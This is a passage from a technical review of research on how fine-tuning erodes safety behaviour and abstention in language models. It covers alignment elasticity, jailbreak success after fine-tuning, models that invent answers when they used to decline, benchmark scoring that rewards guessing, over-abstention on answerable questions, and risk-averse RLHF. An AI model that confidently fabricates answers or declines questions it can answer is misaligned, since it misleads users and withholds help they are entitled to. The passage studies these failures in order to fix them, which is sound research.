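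Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. A spring's stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and its stretch represents the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. A pull puts the same force on both springs, and by Hooke's law that force equals each spring's stiffness times its stretch. If one spring is 1,000 times as stiff as the other, a pull that stretches the stiffer one by a millimeter stretches the other by a meter.

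### Which way the fit changes

The theorem also states that both derivatives are positive, but the paper defines $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ inconsistently. It calls them "normalized" rates and computes each as $\log M$ minus the compression rate, where $M$ is the number of endpoints in the tree. A higher value therefore means better compression, but the next sentence in the paper has it the other way around. For example, if $\log M$ is 10 bits and the code length falls from 7 bits to 6, the normalized rate rises from 3 to 4.

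Two positive derivatives mean that unrelated new data improve the model's fit to both older datasets under the formula, but worsen both fits under the sentence. Ji and colleagues follow the sentence when they interpret the theorem, although their proof uses the formula. In the spring analogy, they consider only the absolute size of the change.

In fact the two changes have opposite signs. The theorem assumes a single model fitted to all the data at once. Before anyone adds $D_3$, that model minimizes $|D_1|L_1 + |D_2|L_2$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are its average losses on the two datasets. Near a minimum, a small change in the model hardly affects the total, so

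$$|D_1|\,\Delta L_1 + |D_2|\,\Delta L_2 \approx 0, \qquad \Delta L_2 \approx -k\,\Delta L_1$$

The factor of $k$ still holds, regardless of the details of the compressor, but if the model gets worse on one dataset, it gets better on the other. The integrals in the proof give the same relation when $l$ is zero, and they show that the loss on the small dataset falls. This happens because the unrelated data make the model rely slightly less on the patterns of the large dataset, which fit the small one badly. The theorem's assumptions therefore don't imply that the model forgets its alignment data.

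The predicted change is also tiny. The proof assumes that the tree's weights follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few branches are very common and most are rare. If the distribution's exponent is 2, the loss on the alignment data in the example changes by about three millionths of a nat for each coded piece of text.

Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory, but the assumption of joint training is a bigger problem, because developers train on the three datasets in turn. In the example, the new data make up only one part in 100,000 of all the text, but they make up all of the text in the final stage. Unless the developer replays some of the older data, the objective at that stage includes neither $L_1$ nor $L_2$, and pretraining can affect the result only through the weights from which fine-tuning starts.

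### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues also tested two effects that they attribute to elasticity. "Resistance" means that a model is easier to train back toward its earlier behavior than forward to new behavior. "Rebound" means that a model with more alignment training loses the effects of that training faster.

The test of resistance used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on each of three datasets and saved at three points during training. Earlier versions were then trained on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

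The results are strikingly consistent, but the two directions of training used different text. Versions with less fine-tuning may write more predictable answers, which would lower the loss in either direction. The experiment also didn't vary the size of the pretraining data, so it doesn't test the ratio in the theorem.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favorable and unfavorable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails in the other. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behavior.

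A higher starting score gives a model further to fall, but doesn't explain why it ended up lower. The levelling off is easier to explain without elasticity. A model trained on unsafe answers should change more slowly as it approaches the behavior in those answers, whether or not its pretrained behavior was similar. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would better distinguish the two explanations. Ji and colleagues also found the effect when they trained on the negative film reviews first and the positive ones second, so it isn't specific to safety.

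Rebound increased with model size in Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, over a range of 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues consider the TinyLlama result consistent with their theorem, because more pretraining text increases $k$.

However, $k$ only compares the changes on the two datasets. In the proof's formulas, the change on the alignment data is proportional to $|D_3|/|D_1|$, so more pretraining text should make this change smaller, and the amount of alignment data should make almost no difference. In the experiments, more pretraining text or more alignment data made the decline faster. The spring analogy doesn't predict the effect of more alignment data either, since a larger dataset is supposed to act like a stiffer spring.

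Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain rebound differently in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. In their account, more alignment training moves a model further from its pretrained state, so a stronger force pulls it back. This fits the result but changes how the analogy is used, because the stretch is now the distance from the pretrained state.

### Forgetting when the datasets are equal

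If models forget safety training mainly because the dataset is small, they should forget it no more than other tasks when each task has the same amount of data. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* with the base version of Llama 2 7B. They sampled 2,261 examples for each task and fine-tuned the model for 100 steps on one task and then on another, in both orders.

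The three capability tasks were science questions (ARC), commonsense questions with five choices (CommonsenseQA) and harder yes-or-no commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA 2). The three safety tasks were judging whether statements about demographic groups are toxic (ToxiGenQA), answering questions without relying on social stereotypes (BBQ) and responding gracefully when someone points out that the model has said something unsafe (SaFeRDialogues). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the first task after training on the second. Negative numbers are gains.

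| Pair of tasks | Safety task lost, when first | Capability task lost, when first |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ and science | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| BBQ and CommonsenseQA | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| BBQ and CommonsenseQA 2 | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| ToxiGenQA and science | 6.87 | 0.10 |
| ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2 | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| SaFeRDialogues and science | 3.21 | 0.38 |
| SaFeRDialogues and CommonsenseQA | 0.84 | −0.03 |
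| SaFeRDialogues and CommonsenseQA 2 | 4.36 | −1.00 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, so the size of the fine-tuning dataset can't be the whole cause. The gap was 42 points for BBQ and science but less than 1 point for SaFeRDialogues and CommonsenseQA. Capability tasks also lost points, with CommonsenseQA falling almost 17 after training on BBQ.

A supporter of elasticity could reply that the tasks had equal amounts of data only in fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains a lot of science and common sense, so those skills may have had far more data in total. Dataset size could then still matter, but it would have to include all the text that supports a skill, which the experiment did not measure.

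The content of the second task also seems to matter. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the correct response is that one can't tell. One asks whether rich or poor people in a divided neighborhood use drugs. Ung and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and generally found that it did much worse on the unanswerable ones. If the test is also evenly split, a model that gets every answerable question right and every unanswerable one wrong scores 50%. Accuracy on BBQ was 54.56% after training on science and 51.16% after training on CommonsenseQA.

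This suggests that the model mostly stopped declining to answer, because the second task never rewarded it for declining. In the reverse order, the answerable half of BBQ still rewarded the model for choosing a definite answer, which could explain why science accuracy barely fell. Ung and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results, in which the three largest losses all came from pairs of tasks with similar answer formats. Answers are letters in BBQ, science and CommonsenseQA, and one of two labels in ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.

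The average accuracy also hid differences between groups of people. After the model was trained on CommonsenseQA 2, its ToxiGenQA accuracy fell by 38.05 points on average, but the drop for the worst-affected group was 10.09 points larger. The model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims, whichever capability task it was trained on second.

Performance recovered almost completely when the researchers retrained the model on a random 5% of the safety task's data, or about 113 examples, so the lost skills hadn't been erased.

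### Sharp and wide minima

Ung and colleagues propose that safety tasks are easier to forget because training on them ends in a sharper minimum of the loss. The sharper the minimum, the more the loss rises when the weights change.

Let $\theta_A$ be the weights after training on task $A$, and $\Delta\theta$ the change that training on task $B$ then makes. If the first stage has finished at a minimum, the slope of task $A$'s loss is close to zero, so the rise in that loss depends mainly on its curvature:

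$$L_A(\theta_A + \Delta\theta) - L_A(\theta_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Suppose task $B$ moves the weights a distance of 0.1. The loss on task $A$ can then rise by at most 0.1 nats if $\lambda_{\max}$ is 20, and by up to 2 nats if it is 400. Unlike the elasticity theorem, this formula describes sequential training and doesn't include the size of the dataset.

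The researchers estimated $\lambda_{\max}$ after training on each task alone, using 50 random training examples. BBQ and ToxiGenQA had much sharper minima than the capability tasks. SaFeRDialogues did not, and the model forgot it least among the safety tasks. Across the tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting.

The correlation is strong, but it comes from six tasks, and the experiment didn't change a task's curvature to see whether forgetting changed. Curvature after the first task also can't explain why the same BBQ model lost 46.85 points after training on CommonsenseQA but only 13.52 after CommonsenseQA 2. The minimum was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how far or in which direction training on the second task moved the weights.

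Tests with different learning rates gave mixed support. A higher learning rate on the second task, which moves the weights further, caused more forgetting, as the formula predicts. According to earlier work, a higher rate on the first task should produce a wider minimum and less forgetting. This held for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but not for ToxiGenQA, possibly because training on that task had not finished at the lowest rate.

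### Training examples with large gradients

Some examples in the later dataset also do more damage than others. Bach and colleagues measured the gradient of each example in Dolly, the same set of harmless instructions that Budathoki and colleagues used for distillation. A larger gradient means that training on the example changes the model's weights more. The researchers then fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples at a time, choosing those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median, or a random sample.

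| Model and examples | Attack success | KL from pretrained model | KL from original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 2.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 3.2% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
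| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middling gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

All three training sets were the same size, but attack success was about three times as high after training on the examples with the largest gradients as after training on those with middling ones. The researchers trained on each group separately, so this doesn't show that high-gradient examples cause most of the damage in ordinary fine-tuning. The models trained on high-gradient examples also ended up closer to the pretrained model and further from the original chat model. Bach and colleagues take this as evidence for elasticity, and it is a more direct sign of a return to pretraining than the results of the rebound experiments.

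Their evidence about the direction of the gradients is weaker. In one part of the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, the gradients of high-gradient examples had a similarity of 0.119 to the direction from the chat model's weights to the pretrained model's, compared with 0.104 for middling examples. But gradient descent moves weights against the gradient, so a positive similarity, as the researchers define the measure, means a step away from the pretrained weights.

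The high-gradient examples had little to do with safety. Many asked the model to classify something or answer a question from a given passage. Answers in the high-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for middling examples and 201.7 for those with the smallest gradients. Chat models tend to write long answers, so these short ones were unexpected and had an average loss of 5.23 nats per token. Short answers may also have larger gradients if the program averages an answer's loss over its tokens, because the differing gradients of individual tokens cancel out much more in a long answer.

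Bach and colleagues turned this into a method that trains only on the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested it on four tasks in sequence: Dolly, arithmetic, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, attack success fell from 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on a random 20% of examples gave attack success rates of 31.1% and 31.9%, so using less data explains only part of the improvement.

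Gradient clipping, which limits the size of every gradient, helped much less, with an attack success rate of 31.2% on Qwen2.5. The researchers conclude from this that the choice of examples matters, not just the size of the gradients. But they used AdamW, which rescales its steps, so clipping can shrink the gradients without shrinking the steps very much. The test therefore doesn't rule out large changes in the weights as the cause.

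Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better. Attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against Qwen2.5 and 13.3% against Llama 3.1, but average performance on the new tasks was 0.8 and 1.9 points lower, respectively, than with examples that had mid-sized gradients.

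## Fine-tuned models that stop admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop saying that it doesn't know. In experiments from 2025, chat models trained on harmless factual questions began inventing answers where they would previously have declined. Every training example supplied an answer, so the loss did not reward declining, and averaging is probably not the main cause.

### Two opposite errors

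A model abstains when it says it doesn't know or declines to answer for lack of knowledge. To score abstention, a tester first has to find out which questions the model can answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) calls a question known if the model answered it correctly before the new training, and unknown if it answered wrongly. After training, the model can err by inventing an answer to an unknown question or by declining to answer a known one.

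A common score for abstention, F1, counts both errors:

$$F_1 = \frac{2D}{2D + I + N}$$

Here $D$ is the number of unknown questions the model declines, $I$ is the number it answers with made-up information, and $N$ is the number of known questions it needlessly declines.

A useless model can get a respectable F1 score for declining unknown questions. On a test with 50 known and 50 unknown questions, a model that declines all 100 scores 67%, and so does a model that declines 25 unknown questions and no known ones. Testers can tell them apart by subtracting the share of known questions declined from the share of unknown questions declined. This gap is 0 points for the first model and 50 points for the second.

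Models trained to abstain often decline too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model before and after such training. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the share it got right fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. An and Xu tested a standard method that trains a model to decline whatever it got wrong. This method cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 65.3% to 14.6% on science questions that were not in its training data.

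The wording of a test can also make a model abstain needlessly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), GPT-5.4-nano solved 61.9% of a set of logic problems that all had an answer. When the prompt also offered "unknown" as an option, the model chose it 69.4% of the time. It must therefore have answered "unknown" on at least 31% of all the problems despite solving them when that option was absent.

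### Honesty after 60 training steps

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a dataset of factual questions and answers. The model then declined unanswerable questions much less often. When they trained it further on examples that included "I don't know" answers, its honesty score recovered substantially within 60 gradient steps. They took this as a sign that the model could still recognize what it didn't know and was only failing to say so.

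To check, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using only the model's internal activations. The probes worked well on the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, so fine-tuning had left this part of the internal signal largely in place.

The probe results support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The researchers tested the probes on FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, so a probe could succeed by detecting false premises rather than which ordinary facts the model lacks. A probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it to answer.

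### Restoring a fifth of the weights

If fine-tuning mainly damages the expression of uncertainty, developers may be able to undo the damage without retraining the whole model. Shi and colleagues' method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, uses 128 honesty examples and 128 examples of the new task:

1. For each neuron, average the squared gradients of its weights on each set of examples. This gives the neuron's importance for honesty, $s_{\text{hon}}$, and for the task, $s_{\text{task}}$.
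2. Rank the neurons in each layer by $s_{\text{hon}}\log(s_{\text{hon}}/s_{\text{task}})$ and keep the top half. A neuron that matters equally for both scores zero, however important it is.
3. Among these neurons, find the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. Half of the neurons in 40% of the layers is a fifth of the total.
4. Return those weights to their values before fine-tuning.
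5. Adjust the restored weights slightly, so that each layer's outputs on the honesty examples stay close to the original model's even though the other weights have changed.

The table compares this with two ways of using "I don't know" examples. The F1 scores and gaps are averages over five tests.

| Model | F1 | Gap in declining (points) | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 52.0% | 31.1 | 30.65% |
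| "I don't know" examples mixed into fine-tuning | 63.7% | 5.7 | 29.15% |
| Trained on "I don't know" examples afterwards | 70.6% | 33.4 | 27.05% |
| Weights restored | 72.8% | 42.6 | 30.30% |

Restoring the weights took about four minutes and gave the best F1 and the widest gap, with almost no loss of accuracy. Selecting which neurons to restore helped but wasn't essential. Restoring randomly chosen neurons and then applying the final adjustment raised F1 to 65.4%, which achieved nearly two-thirds of the full gain.

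Some of the improvement came from declining more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. On FalseQA, F1 rose from 56.5% to 68.3%, but the gap shrank from 23.3 points to 17.6. If half of the FalseQA questions are unanswerable, these figures imply that the repaired model declined about 89% of the unanswerable questions and 71% of the answerable ones, compared with 50% and 26% before the repair. Training on "I don't know" examples afterwards also raised F1 on FalseQA and narrowed the gap, so the recovery in 60 steps may partly reflect a general increase in declining.

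### New facts and unrelated questions

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a more complete loss of abstention. They taught Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B new facts from three datasets, two fictional and one drawn from news after the models' training ended. They then asked unrelated questions that the models had no way to answer, and people judged whether each reply properly admitted not knowing.

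| Training method | Llama 3 8B, proper abstention | Qwen2.5 7B, proper abstention |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| Replay | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The correct answer is Pope Francis, but Llama's training data predates the news. The original model answered that it had no information about this. After being fine-tuned on fictional facts unrelated to the question, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

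Shen and colleagues argue that models stop admitting ignorance because fine-tuning also shifts their internal activations on questions outside the training data, making unfamiliar questions resemble familiar ones. In the original Llama, final-layer activations for known facts and for fictional ones formed separate groups. After full fine-tuning on one fictional dataset, activations for a second fictional dataset that the model had never seen overlapped with those for known facts.

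They support this with a bound. Let $A(\theta)$ be the average tendency of a model with weights $\theta$ to abstain on questions it can't answer, and $h_\theta(Q)$ its final activations on question $Q$. If $\theta_0$ is the original model, then

$$|A(\theta)-A(\theta_0)| \le C\;\mathbb{E}_Q\,\lVert h_\theta(Q)-h_{\theta_0}(Q)\rVert$$

The constant $C$ depends on how strongly the activations affect the output. The bound means that abstention can't change much unless the activations move. Moving them doesn't necessarily reduce abstention, but if $C$ is large, even a small movement could change it a lot.

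The probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions after fine-tuning, even though the activations overlapped in Shen and colleagues' plot. Both results could hold because the plot shows only a few directions, whereas a probe can use any direction in the full space. The two papers also used different kinds of question, and Shen and colleagues trained their models until they reproduced the new facts almost perfectly, which may have done more damage.

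SEAT limits the shift in two ways. It freezes a random 80% of the weights, and it adds a loss term that penalizes the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's. This term is computed on copies of the training examples in which the subject's name is replaced with an invented one. The penalty is meant to keep a model that learns where one fictional person lives from making up a home for another.

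Each part helped on its own. For Llama on one fictional dataset, the abstention rate was 63.0% with only the altered examples, 80.6% with only the frozen weights, and 95.4% with both. The models still recalled 99.1% of ordinary facts on average, so they had not begun to decline every question.

### Missing, contradicted or outweighed

Training can make a model less likely to abstain when it should for three reasons. The data may contain no questions that call for abstention, they may include answers to questions that the model should decline, or they may contain good examples of abstention that have too little weight in the average loss. Only the third reason fits the claim that averaging causes models to neglect rare behaviors.

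Fine-tuning on HotpotQA probably teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. After fine-tuning, the model still answered only about 31% of test questions correctly, so it probably didn't know the answers to many of the training questions either. Training on those questions still made "I don't know" less likely and a definite answer more likely. When every training question is paired with a definite answer, the model with the lowest average loss never abstains. Giving more weight to the examples with the highest loss could reduce abstention further, because those are often the questions that the model can't answer.

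The SEAT results fit this account. Freezing most of the weights raised abstention from 0% to 80.6% with the same training examples and averaged loss. The models could therefore learn the new facts and still abstain on unrelated questions, but nothing in the loss preserved that behavior. SEAT's altered examples put abstention back into the objective, since the original model would usually decline to answer questions about invented people.

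Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested more directly how the weight of training examples affects abstention. They estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected abstention in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and used these estimates to select 2.5% of the data. They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after doubling the weight of the selected examples, deleting them or rewriting their answers.

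Doubling the weight of the selected examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention, and other weights didn't produce a clear pattern either. Rewriting the examples' answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as definite answers made the models abstain less. The selected examples could therefore influence abstention, so a poor choice of examples doesn't explain why changing their weight did so little.

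The researchers found the same contrast when they repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests. OLMo 2 7B originally had a safety score of 79% on one set of jailbreaks. The score was 78% after they doubled the weight of the examples that seemed most helpful for refusal, 88% after they rewrote the answers in those examples as refusals, and 33% after they rewrote them to comply.

The number of abstention examples still matters. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B 150 new facts and raised the share of abstention examples in the training data from 10% to 50%. The abstention rate rose by nearly 53%, while accuracy fell by 6.2%. Too few examples can therefore leave abstention weak. But adding examples changes the content of the training data as well as the weight on abstention, so this result only partly supports the averaging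 explanation. Shi and colleagues saw the opposite problem. When they mixed a small portion of "I don't know" examples into HotpotQA, the model declined to answer almost indiscriminately, so the other examples did not outweigh these few.

### Scores that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers can also discourage models from abstaining by how they grade answers. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared language models to students who guess on an exam because a blank answer scores zero. They extended the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

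Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right should guess only if

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L=3$, guessing pays only above 75%. Ordinary accuracy sets $L$ to zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, show how much this can matter:

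| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than the other model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

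One proposal is to state the scoring rule in each question. When the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%. With the rule stated, a model could abstain in ordinary use without dropping in accuracy rankings.

They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under the usual rules, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score with a penalty of $L=1$ from 43 to 52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the researchers used a version that chose the better answer if wrong answers carried no penalty. This version raised the score at every penalty they tried.

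Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, makes a similar argument about four older benchmarks. On a four-choice question, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns none. Ravikumar also points out that some benchmarks supply the reward in reinforcement learning. GSM8K, for example, gives a model no credit unless it produces the right number, so training on it can discourage abstention directly.

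*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that post-training generally improved abstention, except on questions that left out necessary context. However, it found that one stage of post-training, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made abstention worse. Ravikumar cites a figure from the same paper showing an average 24% decline in abstention after reasoning training, based on only two pairs of models.

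Even on a single question, a guess has a better expected score than an abstention that earns zero. Reporting each question separately, instead of averaging the scores into an accuracy figure, would therefore still reward guessing. The remedy is to change the score for each answer, as An and Xu did in training. Their method samples ten answers to a question and rewards the model for saying "sure" when at least five agree in meaning and "unsure" otherwise. It also rewards correct answers, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat one wrong answer confidently. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the science questions was 14.6% after training with the standard method and 52.4% after training with this one.

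### Caveats inside complete answers

There is much less evidence about caveats, such as "probably" before a doubtful date or a warning at the end of medical advice. Averaging could plausibly matter more for caveats than for abstention, because a decision to abstain determines the whole reply, while a 15-token caveat in a 300-token answer makes up only 5% of the tokens that the loss averages over. None of the studies below tests this.

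Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured the change over time most directly, in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

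The cause of this steep decline is unknown. The 2022 sample contains only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later samples include models from different companies. Developers may have removed disclaimers deliberately, but Sharma and colleagues had no access to the training. They also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer without a disclaimer could still contain a useful warning.

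Disclaimer rates vary widely between studies. In *A Systematic Analysis*, GPT-4o's rate on mammograms had fallen to 0% by November 2024. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, using a broader definition that included statements that the model could not provide a diagnosis. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found them in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but 28% of answers about images. Because rates differ so much across tasks and definitions, a trend in one test can't establish that models in general are losing their disclaimers.

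A useful hedge marks the claims that are likely to be wrong, which a disclaimer repeated in every answer can't do. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so hedging was only a weak sign of error. These figures describe finished models and don't show whether fine-tuning had made their hedging worse.

Developers can train models to hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence in each answer and fine-tunes the model on answers with a phrase added to express that confidence. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model named a dancer in a television series without qualification. After training on hedged answers, it gave a different name and said she was "likely" the right one. These methods add hedges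 on purpose, so they don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning removes them. Researchers could test this by counting the caveats in a model's answers before and after training it on complete answers without caveats.

Common grading methods can miss when a model stops admitting ignorance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an automated judge, already used to check AI-written clinical notes, that was instructed not to flag missing information. The proposed reforms to accuracy scores don't yet cover caveats either. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into correct, wrong and abstaining, and leave answers such as "I would guess..." for later work, while Ravikumar limits his proposal to short answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

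## Training on the worst outcomes instead of the average

Several training methods focus on the worst outcomes instead of weighting all outcomes equally. In most tests, they improved those outcomes and only slightly reduced average performance. These tests also provide some of the best evidence on whether averaging the loss causes training to neglect rare, high-stakes behaviors, because researchers can change the objective and keep everything else the same. But most of the evidence comes from small models and from tasks such as completing film reviews, and few of the tests could show whether a model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

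### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over only the worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose that two models each answer 100 prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 99 of the prompts | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loss on the remaining prompt | 10 | 0.3 |
| Average loss | 0.199 | 0.3 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 2.08 | 0.3 |

Model A has a lower average loss than model B but a higher CVaR at 5%, because model A's five worst losses are one of 10 and four of 0.1, which average 2.08.

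For a loss $Z$ and a fraction $\alpha$, a standard formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

$\eta$ is the threshold at which the tail begins, and $(Z-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. For model A the best threshold is 0.1. One loss in 100 exceeds the threshold, by 9.9, so the average excess is 0.099 and the formula gives $0.1 + 20 \times 0.099 = 2.08$.

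CVaR multiplies the influence of a rare failure by at most $1/\alpha$, which is 20 when $\alpha$ is 5%. If model A failed on one prompt in 10,000 instead of one in 100, its CVaR would be 0.12, and it would do better than model B on both measures. Model B would have the lower CVaR only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.5%.

For the same reason, CVaR over individual tokens would do little for refusals. Losing a refusal that begins once in 10,000 tokens raises the average loss by 0.00045 nats, so it raises CVaR at 5% by at most 0.009 nats. Ordinary words that are hard to predict would fill most of the tail. CVaR is more useful when computed over harm scores for whole replies, on prompts likely to draw harmful replies.

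### Fine-tuning on the worst replies

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model writes replies, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual goal is the highest average score, so very good replies can make up for very bad ones. The risk-averse version works as follows:

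1. Fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, so that it can already write some good replies.
2. Have it write a batch of replies and score them with the reward model.
3. For the first updates, train on the whole batch.
4. Then gradually drop the highest-scoring replies from each batch, until only the worst fraction $\alpha$ remains.
5. Throughout, penalize the model for moving too far from the version produced in step 1.

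The slow start matters because a model that trains only on its failures gets few examples of success. Suppose a run of 1,000 updates starts dropping the best replies after update 30 and reaches its target of keeping only the worst 40% at update 950. At update 490, it still trains on the worst 70%.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In one task the model had to finish a film review from the IMDB website on a positive note. In the other two it had to continue online text from the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts datasets without being toxic. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts; higher scores are better.

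| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

Risk-averse training did better than ordinary RLHF in every row. Of the three GPT-2 results, the one on film reviews is the least certain, because scores varied a lot between the three training runs. GPT-J had only one run.

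Average quality was slightly worse on one measure after risk-averse training. GPT-2's perplexity on positive reviews was 47.4, compared with 44.3 after ordinary RLHF, a difference of about 0.07 nats. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both the reward and the perplexity.

The risk-averse model's replies can also make a review contradict itself, a problem perplexity doesn't capture. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This continuation scored 0.69, while the ordinary model's scored −1.50.

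The reward model's scores determine which replies are in the tail, so nobody has to sort the prompts by hand. Because the method ranks replies to many prompts together, the worst ones come mostly from difficult prompts. The method can therefore help with rare prompts if they appear in the batch and the reward model gives the replies low scores. It helps much less with rare outputs. If a model gives a harmful reply once in a million tries, a run that samples 100,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of including one.

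### Learning where the tail begins

Dropping the better replies also throws away information. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train a small network to predict the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt, and use every reply. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the original model, a reply with reward $R$ counts in training as

$$\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta - R)_+$$

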